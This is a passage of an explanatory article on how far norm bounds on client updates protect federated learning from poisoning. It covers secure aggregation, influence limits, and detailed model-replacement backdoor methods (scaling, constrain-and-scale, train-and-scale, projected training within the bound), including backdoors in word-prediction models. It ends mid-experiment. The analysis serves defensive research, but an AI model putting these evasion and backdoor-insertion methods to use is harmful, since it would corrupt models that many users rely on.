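# How much protection against poisoning do norm bounds on client updates provide in federated learning?

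## What is a norm check, and why is it the check most often used on hidden updates?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices, usually phones. For example, people's own messages are the best data for training a keyboard to predict the next word, but the company that makes the keyboard would rather not collect them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the approach and introduced its standard algorithm. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for Siri's speech recognition, and WeBank for credit-risk prediction.

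A norm check is a safeguard against participants who try to sabotage the shared model. Each device sends the company's server a long list of numbers. The check treats this list as a vector and tests only whether its length, or norm, exceeds a fixed limit. This crude test became common because of how the training works and how little of it the server can see.

### One round of federated averaging

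The participating devices are the clients. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random subset $S_t$ of them and sends each one the current global model, whose parameters form a vector $w_t$. Each selected client $k$ then trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for several passes, by stochastic gradient descent (repeated small changes to the parameters, each of which lowers the error on a small batch of data). It ends up with a local model $w_t^k$ and sends back the difference, $\Delta_t^k = w_t^k - w_t$. This difference is the client's update. The server averages the updates, giving each client weight in proportion to its number of examples, and adds the result to the old model:

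$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \, \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k \, \Delta_t^k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

Here $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. With $\eta = 1$, the new global model is the weighted average of the local models, which is how McMahan and colleagues first wrote the algorithm. The server draws a new set of clients for each round. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a realistic mobile deployment has ten million clients or more, of which the server picks perhaps 100 to 1,000 per round.

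### What secure aggregation hides

The raw data never leave the phone, but an update can reveal what they contain. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) points out that common language models have, for each word in the vocabulary, at least one parameter whose gradient is non-zero only if the user typed that word. Anyone who reads the update can therefore tell which words the user has typed. The server doesn't need to read individual updates, though, because the formula above uses only sums over clients.

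A secure aggregation protocol gives the server only those sums. In the basic version, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to its number and the other subtracts, all modulo some fixed value. Suppose three clients hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9 and work modulo 100. The first and second agree on the mask 40, the first and third on 83, and the second and third on 30. The first client sends 5 + 40 + 83, which is 28 modulo 100. The second sends 7 − 40 + 30, or 97, and the third sends 9 − 83 − 30, or 96. The server receives 28, 97 and 96, which look random, and adds them to get 221. Modulo 100 that is 21, the true sum. Real clients do this for every coordinate of the update, and the full protocol has further layers to handle phones that drop out halfway. The server still learns that somebody in the group typed a given word, but not who.

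Masks hide malicious updates as well as honest ones. Bonawitz and colleagues were worried about a curious server, and in this first analysis they assumed that all users follow the protocol honestly. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) dropped that assumption and pointed out that secure aggregation makes sabotage easier, because the server can neither spot an abnormal update nor trace it to its sender.

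### What a saboteur can do

A compromised client is one whose data or software an attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples, for example by relabeling images of the handwritten digit 7 as 1, and the client then trains as normal. In model poisoning, a term that Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, the attacker can send any vector, such as an ordinary update multiplied by 100. This freedom gives the attacker a large advantage when nobody checks the updates. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised clients with model poisoning, but 400 with data poisoning, to make the model give the attacker's chosen answer half the time.

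Attackers also have different goals. A backdoor, which many papers call a targeted attack, makes the model behave wrongly on inputs the attacker chose while keeping its normal accuracy on others. For example, an image classifier might label cars with a racing stripe as birds but get other pictures right. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy on inputs of every kind. Researchers disagree about which deserves more attention. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, concentrate on backdoors and argue that the operator will eventually notice an untargeted attack because accuracy stops improving. Shejwalkar and colleagues concentrate on untargeted attacks because these affect many users and, in their view, can go unnoticed for a long time.

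Many published model-poisoning attacks depend on scaling, the multiplication in the example above. One malicious update among a hundred honest ones has little effect on the average unless the attacker scales it up. Scaling makes the vector longer, so a limit on length can restrict these attacks.

### Length, rejection and clipping

A norm measures a vector's length, and two norms are relevant here. For the vector (3, −4, 12), the L2 norm, also called the Euclidean norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, $\sqrt{9 + 16 + 144} = 13$. The L-infinity norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs, which is 12.

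The two measures are nearly equal for an update with three entries, but they can differ greatly for one with a million. An update that changes each of a million parameters by 0.01 has an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 10. An update that changes only one parameter, by 10, has a norm of 10 by both measures. An L2 limit of 10 therefore allows both updates, while an L-infinity limit of 0.01 allows only the first. Lycklama and colleagues note that work on robustness often uses L2 limits because honest training can change some parameters much more than others, and an L2 limit allows this.

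Write $B$ for the limit, the norm bound. A server that finds an update longer than $B$ can throw it away, or it can clip it, which means shrinking the vector until its length equals the bound:

$$\Delta \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta\|_2 / B)}$$

With $B = 6.5$, the vector (3, −4, 12) is twice the allowed length, and clipping halves it to (1.5, −2, 6) without changing its direction. Rejecting an honest client's update discards its whole contribution, while clipping only weakens it. The choice makes hardly any difference against a well-informed attacker. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the bound and always sends an update that just fits within it, so the server never has anything to reject.

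Under secure aggregation, the server cannot clip client updates because it has access to neither the vectors nor their lengths. Instead, honest clients clip their own updates to a bound known to everyone before masking them, and each client attaches a cryptographic proof that its hidden vector is within the bound. The server checks these proofs and discards any update that fails, so a compromised client can skip the clipping but cannot get an oversized update into the sum.

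### Why length is cheap to check

Checking whether an update is too long requires only that update and the number $B$. Most of the better-known defences against poisoning also require the other clients' updates, because they look for updates that are unusual compared with the rest.

Trimmed mean is a typical example. For each coordinate, the server sorts the values from all clients, drops the few largest and the few smallest, and averages the rest. If five clients send 1, 2, 2, 3 and 90 for some coordinate, the plain average is 19.6, while the trimmed mean with one value dropped from each end is about 2.3. The coordinate-wise median, a similar method, gives 2. Krum measures the distances between whole updates and keeps the one closest to its nearest neighbours. Multi-Krum repeats this selection to get several updates, then averages them. All of these methods require comparing different clients'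 values, which secure aggregation prevents.

The comparisons take more computation even on unmasked updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues give these orders of growth for the server's computation, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of clients in the round.

| Rule | What the server does | Server cost |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | Shrinks each over-long update, then averages | $d$ |
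| Trimmed mean | Sorts the clients' values in every coordinate, then averages the middle ones | $dn \log n$ |
| Multi-Krum | Measures distances between updates, then averages a selected set | $dn^2$ |

The first entry, for norm bounding, looks too low. Reading $n$ vectors of length $d$ takes on the order of $dn$ steps, so the figure presumably counts the work per client. If the work for all clients is counted for each method, trimmed mean takes more steps than norm bounding by a factor of $\log n$, and Multi-Krum by a factor of $n$. With 1,000 clients in a round, those factors are roughly ten and a thousand, ignoring constants. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between norm bounding and trimmed mean is much smaller than in the table.

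A norm check is easier to run on hidden updates than trimmed mean or Krum because it needs only a separate proof from each client. For trimmed mean or Krum, the parties would have to do the sorting or distance measurements inside a general-purpose secure computation, and Lycklama and colleagues judge the overhead prohibitive.

It took some years of cryptographic work to make norm checks on hidden updates relatively efficient. In one benchmark by Lycklama and colleagues, a proof that 8,192 parameters each stayed within an L-infinity bound took 5.5 seconds to produce and about 0.6 seconds to verify, and practical models have far more parameters. The overhead has since fallen steeply, at least for systems that split the server's role between two organisations that do not collude. Rothblum, Omri and colleagues (2023) report in *PINE* that their L2 check adds about 0.5% to a client's communication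 for a vector of a million entries, while the earlier method they compare it with added more than 1,500%.

Designers of secure aggregation systems have mostly chosen norm checks. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) compares six protocols. Four of them (RoFL, two versions of ACORN, and Armadillo itself) check L2 and L-infinity bounds, and Flamingo doesn't check inputs. The sixth, EIFFeL, accepts generic conditions, but each client's workload grows with the square of the number of clients. That growth may not be due to the choice of check alone, because EIFFeL differs from the others in other ways too. The lattice-based protocol in *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) also has clients prove an L2 and an L-infinity bound.

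RoFL and ELSA are two systems built to enforce the bound. RoFL, by Lycklama and colleagues, uses a single server, which discards any update whose proof fails and flags the sender as corrupt. Lycklama and colleagues claim that norm bounds prevent a class of highly practical attacks in which one client replaces the whole model, but acknowledge that the bounds do much less against attacks that exploit a model's capacity to memorise rare data. ELSA, which Rathee, Shen and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, divides each update between two servers and keeps it private as long as one of them is honest. They report running times up to 305 times shorter than RoFL's. They also claim that filtering by L2 norm works against a large number of sophisticated attacks under realistic conditions, though they acknowledge that no defence stops all poisoning. If either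 server is malicious, ELSA still protects clients' privacy but no longer guarantees that the bound is enforced.

These claims about protection rest on less evidence than the number of systems might suggest. Lycklama and colleagues ran their own poisoning experiments. Rathee and colleagues relied on earlier work for the effectiveness of the L2 filter, and so did Rothblum and colleagues, who cite Shejwalkar and colleagues on untargeted attacks and Sun and colleagues on backdoors.

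Sun and colleagues found that clipping considerably limits the success of known backdoor attacks. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied in *Attack of the Tails* that an attacker who chooses sufficiently rare inputs can still insert a backdoor.

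## What does the bound guarantee mathematically?

The bound limits how far compromised clients can move the global model in one round. Suppose the server gives $n$ clients equal weight, an attacker controls $m$ of them, and every update has length at most $B$. The averaging step then splits into an honest part and a malicious part:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_t^k + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{\text{malicious}} \Delta_t^k$$

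A sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together. The malicious sum has $m$ vectors of length at most $B$, so

$$\left\| \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{\text{malicious}} \Delta_t^k \right\| \;\le\; \frac{\eta\, m B}{n}$$

The attacker reaches this limit when all its clients send the same vector with the maximum allowed norm. The limit is on the change relative to a round in which those clients send zeros. Relative to a round in which they send honest updates, the attack can change the result by up to twice as much, because the honest vectors might have pointed the opposite way.

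Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that without a norm bound, a single Byzantine client, meaning one that may behave in any way, can make the plain average equal any vector $U$. If it knows the other updates, it sends $nU$ minus their sum, where $n$ is the total number of clients. For example, if two honest clients send 2 and 4 and the attacker wants an average of −10, it sends −36, since (2 + 4 − 36)/3 = −10. The same method works for any weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights.

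Sun and colleagues had 30 clients in each round and a server learning rate of 1, so their bounds of 3, 5 and 10 limit how far a single attacker can shift the global model to 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33. They derive these figures from an attacker that trains a backdoored model at most 0.1 away from the current one, then multiplies the difference by 30 to produce an update with a norm of at most 3. Their printed clipping formula adds the updates without dividing by the number of clients, but the figures require that division. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2, so a bound of 3 lets the attacker shift the model about one and a half times as far as a fairly large honest update would.

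We can't tell from the derivation whether a shift of 0.1 is harmless. Sun and colleagues needed an experiment to find that, with one attacker in every round, a bound of 3 stopped their backdoor and a bound of 5 did not.

### Adding up the rounds

Over $T$ rounds, the attacker's contributions add up to at most $T\eta mB/n$. With Sun and colleagues' bound of 3 and one attacker per round, this limit is 10 after 100 rounds.

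In practice $m$ varies because the server picks clients at random. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all clients is compromised, a round contains $\varepsilon n$ of them on average, and the average limit per round is $\eta\varepsilon B$, however many clients take part. With 0.1% of clients compromised, a bound of 3 and a server learning rate of 1, the expected total over 1,000 rounds is at most 3.

A round may by chance contain far more attackers than average, but even if every client in it is malicious, they can move the model by at most $\eta B$. Rules such as Krum have no such limit. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) points out that attackers can control the output of a robust aggregation rule once the sample contains more of them than the rule allows for. In its extreme case, the server picks one client per round. If 0.1% of clients are malicious, the chance of never picking one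 in 1,000 rounds is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

The bound limits only what the attacker adds directly. Honest clients train on the model they receive, so each malicious update also changes the updates they send later, which can help or hinder the attacker.

Honest updates often pull the model back. Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, whose best value is 0, and each honest update moves it halfway there. With nine honest clients and one attacker who always sends +3, the average step is $-0.45w + 0.3$. The model settles at about 0.67, although the bound allows a shift of up to 30 after 100 rounds.

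But later honest training can also carry the model further from where it would have ended up. Suppose the model has one parameter, and its error is lowest at +1 and −1, with a hump at 0 between them. Honest training that starts at 0.05 ends at +1. If a single poisoned update of −0.1 first moves the model to −0.05, honest training takes it to −1 instead. The final models are 2 apart, which is twenty times the size of the poisoned update.

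Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, call this propagation error and derive a limit that includes it. The poisoned and clean models end up no further apart than

$$R = \Lambda\,(1 + dc)^{\Lambda}\,\rho$$

where $\Lambda$ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds, $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\rho$ is the attacker's limit per round, which they set to the compromised fraction times the clipping length. The constant $c$ says how sharply any coordinate of the honest update can change when the model moves. For a single-layer network they calculate $c = 1/4$. With 100 parameters and $\Lambda = 2$, the limit is already $2 \times 26^2$, or 1,352 times $\rho$. With a million parameters it is more than a hundred billion times $\rho$.

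Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may not be tight. The norms also seem to be mismatched, because their definition measures $\rho$ by adding up the absolute values of the coordinates, while clipping limits the L2 norm. For a million parameters, the sum of absolute values can be a thousand times the L2 norm. The theorem covers clipping followed by plain averaging, but the limit it gives for a large network is useless.

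### What a short update can still do

The bound limits the length of an update but not its direction, and attackers can coordinate their directions while honest clients do not. Suppose six clients each send an update of length 3. The four honest updates are at right angles to each other, so their sum has length $\sqrt{4 \times 9} = 6$. The two malicious updates both point along a fifth axis, so their sum also has length 6, and two attackers move the model as far as four honest clients.

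Real honest updates behave somewhat like this. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) measured the angles between client updates under federated averaging and found the updates nearly perpendicular on average. The length of the average update fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of clients, as expected for perpendicular vectors. If the updates were exactly perpendicular, the sum of 90 honest updates would be about 9.5 times as long as a single update, while the sum of 10 aligned malicious updates of the same length would be 10 times as long.

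If the average cosine between honest updates is 0.01 instead of 0, however, the 90 honest updates add up to about 13 times the length of one update and outweigh the 10 malicious ones. This effect grows with the number of clients, because the part that honest updates share adds up in full while the rest mostly cancels.

An attacker can also send updates that point directly opposite the honest average. In *Fall of Empires* (2019), the malicious clients send the honest average multiplied by a small negative number, and the paper proves that Krum can select that vector. Under a norm bound, the honest updates partly cancel each other, which again helps the attacker. In the example with exact right angles, the 10 compromised clients could halt training with updates slightly shorter than the honest ones. That calculation assumes, as *Fall of Empires* does, that they know the honest average. Secure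 aggregation hides the individual updates from them too, so they would have to estimate the average, perhaps from successive global models.

A very small change to a model's weights can change its answer on a chosen input. Consider a classifier that multiplies each feature of an image by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "car" if the score is positive and "bird" if it is negative. Suppose one car has a feature vector of length 10 and a score of 0.5. Moving the weights by 0.1 directly against that vector lowers the score by 1, to −0.5, so the classifier answers "bird". Images whose feature vectors are at right angles to this one keep the same scores. Sun and colleagues' tightest bound allows one attacker a move of 0.1 in one round. Neural networks are more complicated, but Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues prove a theorem that links backdoors in them to adversarial examples, which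 are inputs with small changes that fool a model.

### Rejecting or clipping

Rejection and clipping give the same protection against an attacker who knows $B$, because both let any vector of length up to $B$ into the average and nothing longer. The attacker gains nothing from having a longer vector clipped, since it could have sent the shortened one itself. An attacker who doesn't know $B$ may send a vector that is too long, which rejection would exclude entirely. Sun and colleagues mention that a server could randomise the threshold for this reason.

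Rejecting oversized updates limits a malicious update as much as clipping does, but it can also remove honest updates. If a server rejects 10 honest updates out of 30 and averages the remaining 20, the most one attacker can shift the average rises from $B/30$ to $B/20$. Clipping keeps all 30 updates in the average, so the limit stays at $B/30$.

### Dataset sizes that clients report themselves

Everything so far assumes equal weights, but standard federated averaging weights each client by its number of examples $n_k$. A client's limit is then $\eta B$ times its share of the round's examples. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a "weight attack" that exploits the fact that clients report $n_k$ themselves and the server cannot check it.

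Suppose 30 clients hold 100 examples each, the server weights updates by claimed example count, and the norm bound is 3. If one client claims 100,000 examples, its weight in the average rises from about 3% to 97%, and the most it can move the global model rises from 0.1 to 2.9. Its update still passes the norm check, but the check now provides almost no protection.

The bound therefore has to apply to the weighted update $n_k\Delta_t^k$, which is the vector that enters the sum. With a limit of 300 on the norm of that product, an honest client with 100 examples can still send an update of length 3, while the client that claims 100,000 can only send one of length 0.003. The false claim still nearly stops training, because the server divides by the total of the declared sizes, which makes every client's contribution about 34 times smaller. To prevent this, the server can cap the declared sizes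 too, or divide by a fixed number. It could also ignore dataset sizes altogether, but then a client with 10 examples would get the same weight as one with 1,000.

Weighting client updates by sample size can make attacks worse even when every client reports its size truthfully. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) studied robust aggregation among a few hospitals. In one of its datasets, weighting by sample size increased the damage from an attack by one client, Northeast, by 2.2 to 7.6 points under every robust rule. The increase was largest with the geometric median, where the damage rose from 6.9 to 14.5 points. One hospital among a handful can hold a large share of the data, which is much less likely for one phone among hundreds.

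### L2 and L-infinity bounds

The derivation works for any norm, but the guarantee depends on which norm the server checks. If no coordinate exceeds $b$, the L2 length of a vector with $d$ coordinates is at most $b\sqrt{d}$. For a million parameters and an L-infinity bound of 0.01, this gives the earlier figure of 10. (Lycklama and colleagues give the implied limit as $d$ times $b^2$, which is the squared length, here 100.) Under this L-infinity bound, one attacker among 30 clients could shift the model by 0.33 in total, but no single parameter by more than about 0.0003. An L2 bound of 3 limits the total shift to 0.1 but lets the attacker concentrate all of it on one parameter.

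An L-infinity bound can look weaker than it is when converted to an L2 bound. In Lycklama and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an L2 bound of 5 stopped a backdoor on common inputs, but a bound of 30 was too loose. An L-infinity bound of 0.05 also stopped it. For their network of about 273,000 parameters, that bound allows an L2 norm of up to about 26, close to the L2 bound that failed. But an attacker can reach that norm only by changing every parameter by the full 0.05, which a useful malicious update probably doesn't do. This evidence is weaker than a proof because the attack they tested may not have been the best possible one under an L-infinity bound.

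### Checking only some of the coordinates

An L-infinity bound also allows a shortcut. In RoFL, each client first commits cryptographically to all its coordinates, so that it can't change them later. Only then does the server pick a random subset, and the client proves that those coordinates are within the bound. If a fraction $p_v$ of $\ell$ coordinates is too large and the server checks $s$ of them, it misses the violation with probability

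$$\binom{\ell(1-p_v)}{s} \Big/ \binom{\ell}{s} \;\approx\; (1-p_v)^s$$

Lycklama and colleagues assume that at least 0.5% of the coordinates in a harmful update are too large, and they accept a failure probability of one in a hundred million. Under the approximation, this requires about 3,700 checks for any large model. For a model with 262,000 parameters, that is 1.4% of the coordinates, and the time to produce the proof on a fast machine falls from 154 seconds to 9.

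The 0.5% figure comes from experiments. In an ordinary single-round attack on digit recognition, 82% of the coordinates exceeded the bound. Lycklama and colleagues then tested an attack that scales up only the largest weights and keeps the rest within the bound. On CIFAR-10, this attack always worked when it scaled up 10% of the weights, worked less than half the time with 5%, and never worked with 2% or fewer. On digit recognition, it needed somewhat fewer weights than on CIFAR-10, but still more than 2%.

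This is good evidence about backdoors of that kind, but the influence limit no longer holds in the worst case. A client that makes one coordinate enormous escapes the check 98.6% of the time, and one extreme parameter may be enough to ruin a model. The server sees the sum, so it could notice a coordinate whose average exceeds the bound. A single client could still move that average by roughly $B$ without exceeding the bound, which is $n$ times what the full check allows.

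The shortcut doesn't work for L2 bounds, where the client proves that its squared coordinates add up to less than $B^2$, because the arithmetic is modular. Modulo 97, for example, the square of 10 is 3, so a coordinate of 10 would pass a check with $B = 2$. RoFL therefore has to verify that every coordinate is small before it adds the squares.

### Convergence proofs and certificates

A limit on distance doesn't guarantee that training reaches a good model. Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison of aggregation rules lists norm bounding's theoretical robustness as "Not established", while Krum and trimmed mean have convergence proofs. Those proofs depend on conditions. For Krum, Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, that their updates vary little compared with the true gradient, and that $n$ is greater than $2m + 2$.

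Such a proof may not be possible for a plain norm bound. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that any training procedure that keeps no memory of earlier rounds fails to converge against attackers who coordinate small pushes over time, and clipping each new update and averaging keeps no such memory. In the paper's remedy, each client sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum, and the server uses centered clipping, which limits an update's distance from a reference vector instead of from zero.

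*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes this method as compatible with secure aggregation. However, momentum needs clients that take part repeatedly, and Panda and colleagues assume that a phone takes part only once. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) later presented an attack on centered clipping. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) replace centered clipping with a different rule to reduce bias. Their proof of near-optimal robustness for clients with differing data applies to their own rule, not to centered clipping.

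Other proofs combine clipping with a robust aggregation rule. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) clips the differences between successive gradients, so training can tolerate rounds in which attackers are the majority. When all clients have the same kind of data, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, a result restated in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026). *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) also analyses clipping before a robust rule. The server can't easily run such a rule under secure aggregation, so these guarantees don't apply to a norm check followed by a sum. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) uses clipping for privacy, and its robustness analysis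 doesn't require clipping when there is no privacy noise.

A certificate guarantees that a particular prediction stays the same under a sufficiently small attack. In *CRFL* (2021), the server clips the global model after aggregation and adds random noise to it. At test time, it makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote of their predictions. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) explains that the vote on an input provably doesn't change as long as the attacker's changes to the training data stay below a radius calculated for that input.

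The server can do all this without seeing individual updates, but the certificate requires the noise and the vote, along with assumptions about the attack. For a similar method, *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) finds that the radius shrinks with more attackers, stronger scaling or a looser clipping threshold, and grows with more noise. Noise also reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues report 64.1% accuracy for CRFL and 86.6% for both norm bounding and plain averaging.

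## Does the bound stop one client from replacing the model in a single round?

Yes, a reasonable bound stops it, at least in the experiments so far with one attacker in the round. Single-round attacks matter because an attacker with few devices can't expect many chances. Suppose someone controls one of 83,293 clients, and the server picks 100 of them at random each round. Over 1,000 rounds, the server will pick the compromised client about once on average, with about a 70% chance of picking it at least once. Model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, needs only one selection. As recently as 2026, *CARVY-FL*, a proposal for provably secure federated learning, took a backdoor combined with model replacement as its primary threat.

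### How model replacement works

The attacker first trains a model $X$ that does the normal task well and also contains the backdoor. It then tries to make the server's next global model equal to $X$. Suppose every update enters the server's sum with weight $1/\gamma$. As in the proof by Blanchard and colleagues, an attacker who knew the honest updates could get exactly $X$ by sending $\gamma\,(X - w_t)$ minus their sum. This attacker can't see them, so it ignores their sum and sends

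$$\Delta_{\text{attacker}} = \gamma\,(X - w_t)$$

The new global model is then $X$ plus whatever step the honest clients contributed in that round.

For example, with ten equally weighted clients and a server learning rate of 1, $\gamma$ is 10. If a parameter equals 2.0 and the attacker wants 2.3, an update of 0.3 would move it only to 2.03, so the attacker sends an update of 3.0.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the factor as $n/\eta$, where $n$ counts all participants, not only those in the round. Their image task has 100 participants and a learning rate of 1, so the factor is 100, even though the server selects only 10 clients per round. Their word-prediction task has 83,293 participants and a learning rate of 800, so the factor is about 104. An attacker who knows neither $n$ nor $\eta$ can raise the factor each time the server selects it and test the backdoor on the next global model.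 Factors well above $n/\eta$ did not break the model's normal accuracy, so overshooting is not a serious problem for the attacker.

The attack works best when the model is close to convergence. By then, honest updates mostly reflect quirks in each client's data and largely cancel out, so the sum that the attacker ignored is small. Early in training, all clients are learning the same patterns, so their updates add up to a large step that overwrites the backdoor. In a word-prediction run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors inserted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time.

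### What the attack achieved without a bound

In the image task, the attacker wanted the model to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall. Only the attacker had pictures of such cars. It mixed 20 of them into every training batch of 64, so that its model would learn the backdoor and still classify other images correctly.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had one compromised client take part in a single round, then tracked the global model for the next 95 rounds. Accuracy on the backdoor rose immediately to almost 100% and then declined gradually, with no effect on normal accuracy. When the same client only poisoned its training data, the model never learned the backdoor.

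The word-prediction results were similar. Even a fairly weak backdoor, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. The attacker could insert ten backdoor sentences with one update. The next global model gave the chosen word at least 90% of the time for each sentence, and its normal accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. However, the update's norm grew with each extra backdoor, so a norm bound would also limit how many backdoors one update could insert.

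### Two ways to disguise the scaled update

An update that the attacker has multiplied by 100 is easy to detect if the server can inspect it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore developed two methods for evading a server that checks for abnormal updates.

The first, constrain-and-scale, builds the disguise into the attacker's training. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

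The first term measures errors on a mixture of normal and backdoor examples. The second measures how abnormal the model would look to the server's detector. This second term can be the distance from $w_t$ if the detector checks distances, or one minus the cosine between the attacker's model and the global one if it checks angles. The number $\alpha$ controls how much backdoor accuracy the attacker gives up to make the model look less abnormal. After training, the attacker scales the update as before.

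A hard norm bound makes much of this flexibility useless, because the server tests only length. For a full replacement, $\gamma(X - w_t)$ must be no longer than $B$, so $X$ must lie within $B/\gamma$ of the current model. The penalty pulls $X toward the current model but doesn't guarantee that it ends up within any particular distance. If training finds a working backdoor within $B/\gamma$, the bound offers no protection. Otherwise the attacker has to use a smaller factor, or the server will reject the update.

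The second method, train-and-scale, ignores the detector during training. The attacker trains $X$ until it has learned the backdoor, then chooses the largest factor that the detector allows:

$$\text{factor} = \frac{B}{\|X - w_t\|_2}$$

This update always passes the norm check, but it moves the global model only $B/\gamma$ towards $X$, however far away $X$ is. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that train-and-scale was the better of the two methods against detectors that check only the size of the weights. They explain that unconstrained training increases the weights that matter most for the backdoor.

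Both methods require the attacker to know the limit, which is public when clients have to prove that they respect it. If the server kept the limit secret, the attacker could estimate it by sending longer and longer updates from one client until the server banned that client, or by training a few models itself and measuring how long ordinary updates are.

### Training inside the permitted distance

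Sun and colleagues designed an attack for a known norm bound $B$, using projected gradient descent. The attacker starts from the current global model $w_t$ and trains for a while on normal and backdoor examples. If the result is more than $B/\gamma$ away from $w_t$, the attacker moves it straight back toward $w_t$ until it is exactly that far away. The attacker repeats these two steps several times, then multiplies the total change by $\gamma$, so the update has length $B$ or less.

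Training within the limit can work better than training freely and shrinking the result once. Suppose a model has two parameters, both starting at 0, and the attacker's loss is $10(x-3)^2 + (y-4)^2$, which starts at 106. Free training moves the parameters to (3, 4), a distance of 5 from the start. If the permitted distance is 1, shrinking that change gives (0.6, 0.8) and a loss of about 68. Training within the limit leads to about (0.98, 0.19) and a loss of about 55, because it mostly changes $x$, which affects the loss more.

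None of the three methods lets one client move the global model by more than $B/\gamma$ in a round, so the attack works only if a backdoored model exists within that distance and the attacker can find it. The failure of particular attacks in experiments doesn't prove that no such model exists. Sun and colleagues note that their own attack, which uses repeated projection, may not be the best single-round strategy, and that an attacker might do better by directly searching for the worst update the bound allows.

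### How much of a replacement survives

Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a backdoor that completes "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". With a scaling factor of 80, its update has length 53.3, so the backdoored model is 53.3/80, or about 0.67, away from the global model. Full replacement requires a factor of 100 and therefore an update of length 67. Clipping the update to a norm bound would remove any part of that length above the bound.

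Now suppose the bound is 15, a value they used in a separate experiment with clipping. The attacker can scale its change by only about 22.5, so the global model moves 0.15 of the way towards the backdoored model instead of 0.67. About 23% of the shift remains, which is still far more than the 1% that an unscaled update would contribute.

The same calculation for their other variants of the sentence gives different results:

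| Last word of the prompt | Word the attacker wants | Length needed for full replacement | Share that survives a bound of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | palatable | 112 | 13% |
| is | delicious | 67 | 23% |
| looks | delicious | 57 | 26% |
| is | amazing | 47 | 32% |
| tastes | delicious | 33 | 45% |

The attacker can use a smaller update when the prompt is rarer or the word they want the model to suggest is more common. Changing what follows "tastes" takes a smaller update than changing what follows "is", because "tastes" is much rarer in the training data. Getting the model to suggest "palatable" takes a larger update because the word is rare.

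These percentages measure distance, and the backdoor's accuracy need not fall in proportion. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the accuracy stayed high with scaling factors somewhat below 100. An attacker who trained within the permitted distance might also find a backdoored model closer than those in the table. The calculation shows that the bound removes most of the attacker's scaling, but it would take an experiment to show whether the remaining scaling is enough to install the backdoor.

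### Single-round experiments with a bound

Lycklama and colleagues ran such an experiment on two tasks in their work on RoFL. The first uses Federated-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits divided by writer among 3,383 clients. The second uses CIFAR-10, whose images were divided unevenly among 100 clients.

| | Federated-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clients per round | 30 | 40 |
| Accuracy before the experiment | 88% | 80% |
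| Backdoor | Sevens from 30 writers read as ones | Green cars labelled as birds |
| Attacker's scaling factor | 30 | 100 |
| L2 norm bound | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Most that one client can move the model | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The last row is the bound divided by the scaling factor. The factor for CIFAR-10 is 100, not 40, because the server gives each update a weight of 1/100, as in the image task of Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

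One compromised client took part in round 5. The models were already fairly accurate, so honest updates changed them little, which favours the attacker. Without a bound, the client's scaled update inserted the backdoor in that single round on both tasks.

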